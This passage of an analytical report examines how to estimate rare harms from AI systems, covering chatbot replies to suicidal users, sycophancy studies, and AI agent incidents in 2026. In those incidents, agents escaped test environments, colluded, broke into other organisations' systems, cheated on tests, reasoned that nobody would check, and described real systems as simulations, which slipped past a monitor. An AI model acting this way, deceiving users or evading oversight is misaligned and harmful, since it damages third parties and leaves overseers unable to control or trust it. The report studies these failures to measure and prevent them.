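| Separate safety test, requests for instructions | August version of GPT-5 | 19.5% to 11% | 44% |
| Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations | GPT-4o | Not given | 52% |
| Ordinary conversations | Before the new safeguards and model | Not given | 65% |

All five measurements show a large improvement, including the only one from ordinary conversations, but they all come from OpenAI, which has an interest in the result. The error rate also depends on the choice of conversations. The same August model failed 12.6% of one safety test and 19.5% of the other.

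Mengesha and colleagues assumed that the share of inadequate replies fell from 60% to 8%, a reduction of 87%, while the clinicians found only 52% fewer inadequate replies than from GPT-4o. If inadequate replies fell by only 52%, and not until October, their share in 2025 would have been about 49% instead of 33%, and their number would have risen to 5.9 million.

Other companies' chatbots may not have improved at all. If they handled a third of the conversations and stayed at 60%, while ChatGPT improved as little as in the previous example, the overall share for 2025 would be about 52%. A drop that small from 60% would be hard to distinguish from no change.

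The estimate of 12 million conversations has problems too. OpenAI measured the 0.15% in 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues applied it to both years. That figure also counts users per week, so someone who had five such conversations in a week counts once. It covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so it leaves out people who hinted at it. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots between 2024 and 2025, relevant conversations more than tripled. This would increase the number of bad replies in 2025 but not the share, because the researchers calculated that number by multiplying conversations by the assumed share.

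I think many more people talked to chatbots about suicide in 2025 than in 2024, and that ChatGPT's average reply to them got better. I am less sure that the total number of bad replies rose over the year as a whole, and the figures of 2.4 million and 4 million are too unreliable to quote as counts.

An average can also hide a group for whom things got worse. Most of the well-known cases involve teenagers, but the estimate combines users of all ages. Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate analyses of teenagers and of character chatbots, which would be the best way to look for a susceptible subgroup in this kind of data.

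### Use for support, and possible benefits

Surveys suggest that many people now seek emotional help from chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey published in 2026 in which 35% of American adults under 50 said they used AI tools for mental health support at least weekly. In another survey, 12% of teenagers said they used AI companions for emotional support. These figures show how many people chatbots could help or harm, but they don't measure the effects.

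The Danish psychiatric notes include six patients whose suicidal thoughts or self-harm a chatbot may have worsened and 32 whom chatbots may have helped in some way, but they aren't enough to estimate the rate of either outcome.

Trials with real patients are rare. Reiter's *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* describes one in which 100 patients talked to a Google health chatbot before seeing a doctor. Physicians watched and could stop any session that seemed harmful or distressing, but never had to. Because the trial had only 100 patients, the true rate of such sessions could still be as high as 3%. The patients were also supervised and preparing for a medical appointment, which is very different from talking to a chatbot alone about wanting to die.

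Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis should subtract any harm that AI prevents. By their figures, about 8 million conversations in 2025 had adequate replies and 4 million did not. If one adequate reply in 10,000 prevented a death and one inadequate reply in 5,000 caused one, chatbots would have prevented 800 deaths and caused 800. The suicide rate would not change, but 800 families would have good reason to blame a chatbot.

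A death that a chatbot helped prevent leaves no police file, lawsuit or database entry. Even a perfect record of severe cases would therefore include all 800 deaths that chatbots contributed to, but none of the 800 they helped prevent.

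## Flattery and weakened judgement among ordinary users

Breakdowns and suicides are too rare to show whether chatbots have slightly impaired the judgement of millions of other people. Researchers have looked for such harm in ordinary conversations and in experiments on people who are not ill. They have found good evidence that flattery affects ordinary users, but no good evidence that the typical user is worse off than someone without a chatbot.

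### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more flattering. AI researchers call excessive agreement or flattery *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, by OpenAI's count, which makes this the clearest case so far of a company making its chatbot worse for all its users.

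The problem came from training. OpenAI has a model write responses to prompts, scores them with several *reward signals*, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, as well as newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked like an improvement alone. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the new signal probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

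OpenAI did not test for flattery before the release, and the tests it did run gave good results. In an A/B test, a small group of users got the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and went ahead. Because the A/B test involved real users, it could have shown whether the new version was bad for them, but OpenAI used it to measure approval, and people approved of being flattered.

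Users soon complained about the model's tone, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen a problem in feedback and its own monitoring. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about a day. In its first public explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

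People noticed the problem within a few days, without needing a severe case, because they could see the flattery on the screen. Severe cases would have been a much slower warning. If an illness strikes one person in 10,000 every year, about 550 of the 500 million users would fall ill in four days even without the update. If the update had raised that rate by a tenth, it would have added about 55 cases, and doctors might not have seen most of them for weeks.

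Nobody has published a measurement of how the update affected users' beliefs or decisions. The first strange emails to OpenAI's leaders arrived in March, before the update, so it can't have caused them. Withdrawing it may not have ended the problem, since OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time before the update.

### Rating 1.5 million conversations

In the largest search for milder harm, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, lead them to make value judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they could usually see only the conversation, not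 what the user did afterwards.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude flatters the user or leaves a mistaken statistic uncorrected | Claude supports a questionable belief or gives biased information | Claude confirms a delusion, such as a government plot, or makes up information |
| Distorted value judgements | The user occasionally asks what Claude thinks is right | The user regularly asks Claude for moral verdicts, such as whether they are a good person | The user trusts only Claude's moral judgement |
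| Distorted actions | The user asks for advice on a small decision, such as when to send a message | The user repeatedly asks Claude what to do about important decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several parts of life |

To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small Claude model first removed those that were barely relevant, such as requests for computer code, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each from "none" to "severe".

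The researchers compared Opus's ratings with those of a person who had rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Three of the scales are in the table, and the other four covered circumstances that might increase the risk, such as an emotional attachment to Claude. Of the 350 ratings, 74% matched exactly and 96% were within one level. That is fairly good agreement on such a subjective question, but 50 conversations is a small sample, and a difference of one level is enough to change a rating from moderate to severe.

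### Mild conversations for each severe one

Anthropic's summary of the study gives the rate for each level, from which we can calculate severity ratios.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Mild conversations per severe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 22 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 30 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 128 |

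The ratios of mild to severe cases differ by a factor of nearly six, even though they come from the same chatbot, week and method. An analyst who applied the ratio for beliefs to the severe cases of distorted action would estimate one mild case in 270 conversations instead of one in 47. Pooling the three types gives a ratio of 37, which is too high for beliefs and far too low for actions. Ranking the types by their severe cases would also give the wrong priorities, because distorted actions are the rarest type at the severe level but the most common at the mild level.

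The ratios are different again for the circumstances that might increase the risk. For each severe case, there were about eight mild cases of emotional attachment and about 17 of dependence on Claude. Among users who treated Claude as an authority over them, moderate cases were rarer than severe ones, so the numbers don't form a triangle. The classifier also wrongly flagged users who made Claude call *them* "Master", which may partly explain this.

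Errors in the ratings could change the ratios a great deal. If Opus wrongly rated one in ten moderate conversations about beliefs as severe, and made no other mistakes, more than half of the conversations it called severe would be moderate. The true severe rate would be about 1 in 3,200, and there would be 53 mild conversations for each severe one instead of 22. The first, smaller model probably lowered the ratios too, because in a test on 5,000 conversations it removed about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion and a larger share of the mild ones.

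These are also ratios of conversations, not people. Someone who discussed the same delusion with Claude every day would account for seven severe conversations in the week.

### Whether "mild" means harm

Many of the mild conversations probably harmed nobody. The researchers' instructions to the classifier include, as examples of mild cases, a user who asks whether to send an email now or in the morning and gets a sensible answer, and another who keeps asking whether to buy a Honda or a Toyota. Asking a friend the same questions would not usually count as a loss of judgement.

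The instructions also give mild or moderate ratings to conversations that could be very harmful. In one rated mild, a user wants to stop taking antidepressants abruptly, and the chatbot does too little to challenge the user's belief that the drugs cause permanent brain damage. In another, rated only moderate, a chatbot repeatedly encourages a patient with stage 3 cancer to replace chemotherapy with coffee enemas and vitamin C, which could kill the patient. The scale mostly measures how far the chatbot and the user went in the conversation rather than how badly the user might suffer. We therefore can't use a severity ratio from this scale to estimate how many people suffered a lesser harm for each one who suffered a grave harm.

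Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600, the user seemed to regret something they had done, typically sending a message that Claude had drafted. These figures are probably underestimates, because most people who regret a message don't come back to tell the chatbot.

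The researchers looked for these signs only in conversations rated moderate or severe, and nobody has checked the mild ones. They found them in about 720 conversations, roughly a tenth of those with at least moderate potential for distorted beliefs. If one in 100 mild conversations had left someone with a false belief, that would add about 250 cases in the sample. If one in ten had, it would add about 2,500, and most of the harm would come from conversations that looked mild.

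### The rising trend and the approval ratings

Anthropic deletes most conversations after a while, so the researchers looked for a trend in a sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

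A rise in the potentially harmful share of rated conversations could be a reporting artefact, because people choose whether to rate a conversation. Suppose that 1,000 users rate a conversation one month, 400 of them because Claude made a basic mistake, and that 30 of the 1,000 conversations are potentially harmful. If a better model makes only 100 such mistakes and nothing else changes, the number of rated conversations falls to 700. The potentially harmful share then rises from 3% to 4.3%, although there are still only 30 such conversations.

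The researchers raise this possibility. They ruled out the explanation that users had merely moved towards riskier topics, because the share also rose within those topics. Users seemed more vulnerable as the year went on, but they may just have become more willing to talk about their problems. The rise was gradual, which counts against the new models being the only cause. Anthropic says that flattery has declined from one generation of its models to the next, but harm could still rise as people bring more personal questions to Claude.

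Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially harmful conversations more often than to others, across all three types of distortion. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of regretting what they had done, but stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. People who believe something false don't know it is false, so their approval is a particularly poor guide to whether a chatbot has misled them.

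OpenAI had added thumbs-up ratings of this kind to GPT-4o's training, but other companies' training does not necessarily reward distortion. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to predict which responses people would prefer, using 360 invented prompts that invited bad answers. Picking the response it rated highest out of as many as 32 did not much change how common harmful answers were. The prediction model was therefore less biased than raw thumbs-up ratings, but it provided little protection.

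### Experiments on flattery

Experiments can show whether flattery changes people because researchers assign it at random. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

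They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of a flattering reply compared with a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
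|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These are large effects for a single conversation. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI changed them significantly. Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50% after flattering ones.

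The main weakness of these experiments is that every participant received advice. In the live chat, participants' average belief that they were right was about 4.2 after criticism and 5.2 after flattery. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether flattery made people more sure they were right, the critical chatbot made people less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say that participants often took neutral replies as support.

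Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include people who had no chat. Each of the 1,510 American participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to give a stranger, how to invest, or what a company would earn. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked for a few minutes to an ordinary chatbot or one told to flatter more.

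The ordinary chatbot flattered people, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's first leaning. Yet it moved people away from that leaning, and the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers who made predictions, 82% had expected the gap to grow.

One explanation is that people had already thought of the arguments for their own side. Suppose a chatbot gives six arguments for a user's view and four against. A user who had thought of none of them gets more reasons to be confident. A user who already knew five of the six arguments for the view gets one new reason for it and four against, and may well change their mind. The ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, which fits the idea that people learned something useful.

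More flattery weakened this benefit, and people who used the extra-flattering chatbot made choices that did not differ measurably from those of people who had not chatted at all. Both studies therefore indicate that flattery pushes people towards what they already think, but they differ on whether an ordinary, somewhat flattering chatbot is worse than none, which only Conlon and Schwardmann tested. People were already using ChatGPT before the GPT-4o update, so the relevant comparison is between more and less flattery. On that comparison, both studies suggest that the update would have made ordinary users' judgement slightly worse while it lasted.

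People have much less pride at stake when dividing a few dollars in an experiment than when deciding whether to apologise to a sister, so they may be more willing to listen to the other side. This could also help explain why Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked the extra flattery less, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. The studies also compared flattery with different alternatives, and few people enjoy a chatbot that tells them they are in the wrong.

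Other experiments found similar effects from adding flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a less flattering chatbot corrected more of novices' wrong beliefs about a problem. Conlon and Schwardmann cite work by Rathje and colleagues in which standard chatbots did not change people's attitudes on four divisive political issues, though deliberately flattering ones sometimes did. They also cite a less reassuring experiment by Batista and Griffiths, which suggests that using AI can make people more likely to look only for evidence that fits their first guess.

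### Emotional dependence

Flattery might do more harm over weeks than in one conversation. In the longest of these experiments, a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst outcomes. For this trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

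The differences between these groups were small. On a five-point scale of emotional dependence, people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower than those using text, after adjusting for time spent. People who discussed personal topics scored 0.06 points lower than those who could choose any topic, but were 0.03 points lonelier on a four-point scale. Over the four weeks, loneliness fell by 0.02 points on average, and people also saw slightly less of others. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes.

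The heaviest users were still lonelier and more dependent after adjustment for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to spend, so heavy use may not have been the cause. Most stayed close to the required five minutes, while a few spent much longer, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day.

This long tail of heavy users may be a susceptible subgroup, but their greater exposure could also explain their dependence, since an ordinary person who talked to a chatbot for five hours a day might become dependent too. Separating the two explanations would require a trial that assigned different amounts of use at random. The results on personality are better evidence for a subgroup, since people who form strong emotional attachments tended to end up lonelier, and those who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it. Fang and colleagues describe these analyses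 as exploratory.

The trial is reassuring about light use, because dependence started low and the average person changed very little. But it provides almost no evidence about use like that in the severe cases, where people often talked to a chatbot for hours at a time.

### Everyone a little, or a few people a lot

The same average effect can come from a shift across the whole population or a larger shift in a susceptible subgroup. When flattery raised people's belief that they were right by one point on average, it could have moved everyone by one point or only a third of them by three.

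In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault in their letters after critical replies, compared with 50% after flattering ones. Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, at least a quarter of participants would have done so after criticism but not after flattery, which is too many to be a small, fragile minority. The effects held across age, sex, personality and experience with AI, though people who liked AI or thought the adviser objective reacted more strongly. The researchers concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible.

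This is the best evidence for a whole-population shift, but it covers only how people judge their own quarrels after different kinds of advice. It doesn't rule out a much stronger reaction in a subgroup. If 1% of people were prone to delusions, an experiment with 800 participants would include only about eight of them, too few to change the average much. Conlon and Schwardmann's result counts against a general shift for the worse from ordinary chatbots. It also counts against frequent users being especially vulnerable, since those who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning than others did.

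A computer simulation suggests that severe harm does not require a vulnerable user. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), simulated users who reasoned perfectly from the evidence could become convinced of something false because they didn't realise that the chatbot was choosing its answers to please them. Users who suspected flattery were misled much less often, but still more often than with a chatbot that made random mistakes. The simulation shows that the whole-population explanation is possible, but not how often real people spiral this way.

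In the Claude conversations, distortion was more common when users seemed vulnerable, which could mean that the harm is concentrated in a subgroup. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. But the same AI model rated both vulnerability and distortion from the same text, so signs of distress may have raised its distortion ratings. Topic could also explain some of the link, because people in distress are more likely to talk about relationships. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

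Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation separately, so their data don't show how many people the mild conversations came from. Suppose each user has ten conversations a week, and one in 60 conversations has mild potential for distorted beliefs. If these were spread at random, about 15% of users would have at least one in a given week, and nearly everyone would have one within a year. If they all came from the same people, as few as 2% of users could be having them, week after week.

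A company could learn much more from the A/B tests it already runs. If an update doubled the rate of conversations with mild potential for distorted beliefs, from 1 in 60 to 1 in 30, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting the change with about 1,400 users on each version and one conversation from each user. Detecting a doubling of the severe rate would take about 31,000 users on each version. The company could also count how many different users had such conversations over several weeks, to see whether the update had affected nearly everyone or mostly the same few people.

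## AI agents: predicting rare failures from tests and early incidents

An AI *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running programs and using websites. A user's fragile state of mind can't explain an agent breaking into another company's computers. Agents also leave a written record of nearly everything they do, so a developer can look for both minor and severe misbehaviour in the same data.

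### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills without many of the safeguards it uses in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were largely trying to cheat on the test. Redwood Research investigated the incident with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately helped one another, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

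The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that in six of these runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a seventh such run, which was a fourth incident, among transcripts that its first search had missed. The tests' instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real.

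OpenAI paused some of its training and now requires automatic monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning when they use tools in training or tests. Anthropic introduced monitors that can stop a run, added tests modelled on the incidents, and agreed to an independent investigation by METR. The European Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month or in January. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, but it exempts research, and some legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing.

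Even the severe cases were easy to miss here, although severe harm usually comes to light before milder harm. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. In the most worrying incident, one of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent kept describing everything as a simulation in its written reasoning. The monitor flagged about half when Anthropic hid that reasoning from it.

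### Did minor oversteps go with severe ones?

The rate of these incidents depends almost entirely on the denominator. Six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further incidents as severe, for a rate of seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. But when Anthropic recreated the conditions in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The rates may be low mostly because those conditions seldom arose.

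The larger search also found the four known incidents again, which is a useful but small check. A search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four.

OpenAI's incident was concentrated in particular tasks too. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. In at least three of Anthropic's four incidents, the agent had trouble reaching the target it was supposed to attack. The susceptible subgroup in these incidents may have been tasks that an agent couldn't complete honestly, rather than vulnerable users.

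Anthropic used a classifier to search records of its models' training for milder versions of the same behaviour, and counted episodes in which a model recognised a rule, reasoned its way around it and then broke it. In the most common form, which made up 42% of the episodes flagged for Mythos 5, the model decided that nobody would check.

| Claude model | Minor oversteps, late in training | Severe actions in the simulation |
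|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2.6% | 21% |
| Mythos Preview | 2.1% | – |
| Mythos 5 | 2.0% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 33% |

Ranking these models by their minor oversteps would have made Mythos 5 look the safest. The comparison is rough, because the models were trained on different mixtures of tasks and the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic says it is unclear how closely minor oversteps are related to severe ones.

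A second simulation measured how often eight Claude models tried to get out of a closed environment while doing ordinary technical work. The correlation between these attempts and severe actions in the first simulation was only about 0.2, and it would have been negative without Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 never tried to get out, yet it took severe actions in a third of its runs in the first simulation.

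The mismatch may arise because severe harm takes skill as well as willingness. Opus 4.6 did worse than Mythos 5 on a test of biased reasoning, but as an older model it may be less able to turn a bad argument into a successful attack.

Minor oversteps were more useful as an early warning. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signs. As with Heinrich's triangle, a minor incident could have shown managers where to look, even if there was no fixed ratio of minor to severe incidents.

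A warning sign is useful only if it does not appear constantly. Every model committed minor oversteps in 2–3% of training episodes, so a developer that treated each one as a sign of disaster could not finish training a model. The oversteps that OpenAI's team saw in May were more specific, since they involved the same unauthorised communication and internet access as the later attack.

Rates from ordinary use are scarcer. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. METR began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The list has no denominator, so it doesn't give a rate.

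*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for ChatGPT. One minor deception it tracked was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This happened in 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, or about one in 2,800. A developer can measure that rate accurately, which is impossible for an event that has happened four times.

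### Why ordinary tests miss rare failures

Suppose that a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that we can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean result 5% of the time:

**(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n***

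The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures in a million uses. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take 3 million clean trials.

Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 that happened at least 0.003% of the time, and found none. The formula gives the same threshold for a sample of 100,000 with no failures. A failure at that rate would happen 30,000 times a week in a product with a billion weekly conversations. Williams and colleagues also point out that a million test conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of catching it would be about 10%.

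The formula underestimates the possible failure rate when the trials aren't independent. If 10,000 agents work in groups of 100 and each group shares everything it learns, one agent's discovery can lead all 100 in its group to misbehave. The test then has only 100 independent trials, and seeing no failures can't rule out failure in 3% of groups. The 1,200 agents in OpenAI's incident were supposed to be separate, so a tester would have had no reason to make this correction beforehand.

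Testers can make rare failures easier to find by choosing inputs likely to cause them, then adjusting the result to match ordinary use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that this causes many failures during the test, which may be dangerous if they are severe.

### Forecasting from the worst test results

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method that can work even when the test produces no failures. A model's answer to the same query varies, so a query that got a safe answer once might get a bad one 1% of the time. They measure this chance, *p*, for every test query and convert it into a score:

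***ψ* = −log(−log *p*)**

Extreme value theory, which traffic researchers use to estimate crashes from near misses, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern. If *S*(*ψ*) is the share of queries that score above *ψ*, then for high scores

**log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b***

Jones and colleagues find *a* and *b* by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores. Among *n* queries, the worst should score about as high as the level that only one query in *n* exceeds. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives that score, which they then convert back into a probability:

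***ψ*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a***

***p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−*ψ*(*n*)))**

For example, a developer might test 1,000 system prompts, the instructions that adapt a model to a particular job, and measure how likely the model is to choose an action that increases its own power. Suppose one prompt in 100 gives at least a 1% chance of that choice, and one in 1,000 gives at least a 10% chance. The line through these two points has *a* = −3.32 and *b* = −9.68.

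| Number of prompts | Chance of the bad choice with the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 10% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 32% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 56% (forecast) |
| 1 million | 75% (forecast) |

No prompt in the test made the model more likely than not to choose the bad action, but the forecast is that about one in 54,000 prompts would.

The forecast is very sensitive to the worst few results. If the worst prompt in the test had given a 5% chance instead of 10%, the forecast would have been one prompt in 2.5 million.

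A model can also be dangerous without any single bad query. The chance of at least one failure across *n* queries is

**1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)**

With a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure, this comes to 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 100,000 system prompts and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast probability was wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In the cases that matter most, where no sampled prompt made the bad choice more likely than not, the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

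Forecasting how many prompts would cause the bad choice was harder. The typical error was a factor of about 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the bell curve. In separate tests of deliberate misuse, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. A developer could use forecasts this accurate to distinguish between one expected failure a year and thousands, but not between one and five.

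The tests covered forecasts only up to about a thousand times the sample size, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would be too expensive. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts with a related method, but it used 30% of 7,725 queries to predict the other 70%, so the unseen set was only a little over twice the size of the sample. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* instead trains the model so that a small test better predicts its worst failures.

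### When the forecasts go wrong

These forecasts depend on real use resembling the test. Jones and colleagues assume that it does and did not study cases where it doesn't. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when it added ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A forecast based on the model without these additions could therefore be a hundred times too high for ordinary users, and a forecast based on ChatGPT could be a hundred times too low for OpenAI's own laboratory.

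Williams and colleagues tried to make tests more realistic by taking real ChatGPT conversations and having a new model write the next reply. Their forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. When a rate changed by at least half, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But they forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, one-twentieth of the true rate, mainly because the simulated setup did not match the real one. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming each rate would match the previous model's.

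A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled their simulated conversations as tests at a rate much closer to the rate for real conversations.

Models may have behaved worse in Anthropic's simulation than they would in real use, although the usual worry is that they behave better in tests. Whenever a model took a severely harmful action, its reasoning had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. The 82% for Mythos 5 may therefore be too high for situations the model believes are real. But a developer can't simply exclude these cases, because in the original incident the model also described the real internet as a simulation.

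New failures are the hardest to forecast, because Jones and colleagues' method can't score a bad behaviour until someone has defined it. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later showed that an automated search of simulated conversations would have found it before release, but calculator hacking was fairly common. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether the exercise was real, so it had no scores to use in forecasting the incidents.

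### From common to rare, and from rare to common

Jones and colleagues reason from common events to rare ones. Someone who takes a severe incident as evidence of widespread minor oversteps reasons in the opposite direction. Both inferences depend on the minor and severe events having related causes, and both would have been misleading for the Claude models. Mythos 5's low rate of minor oversteps in training would have suggested few severe actions, and its severe incident would have suggested more minor oversteps than in other models.

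The two directions differ in how easily a developer can check them. A developer may not learn whether a forecast of rare failures was right until after millions of uses, and by then the failures have happened. After a severe incident, a developer can immediately search its existing records for minor oversteps, as Anthropic did. Anthropic had not tracked biased reasoning closely before the incidents, but it then found mild forms of it in the training of all five models it examined.

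That search also helped with prevention. Anthropic compared the released Mythos 5 with a version that had more training on respecting limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the released model averaged 4.1 and the other version 2.8. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave some of this training out of Mythos 5. Anthropic also has a definition of the behaviour and a way to grade it, so it could score test tasks and use the worst results to forecast severe cases in future models.

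## Reporting laws and the design of a surveillance system

Anthropic could search for milder versions of its agents' misbehaviour because it already held the records. Regulators have no similar records. New laws require AI companies to report some serious incidents, but not how many people use the system or how often it causes less severe harm.

### What companies have to report

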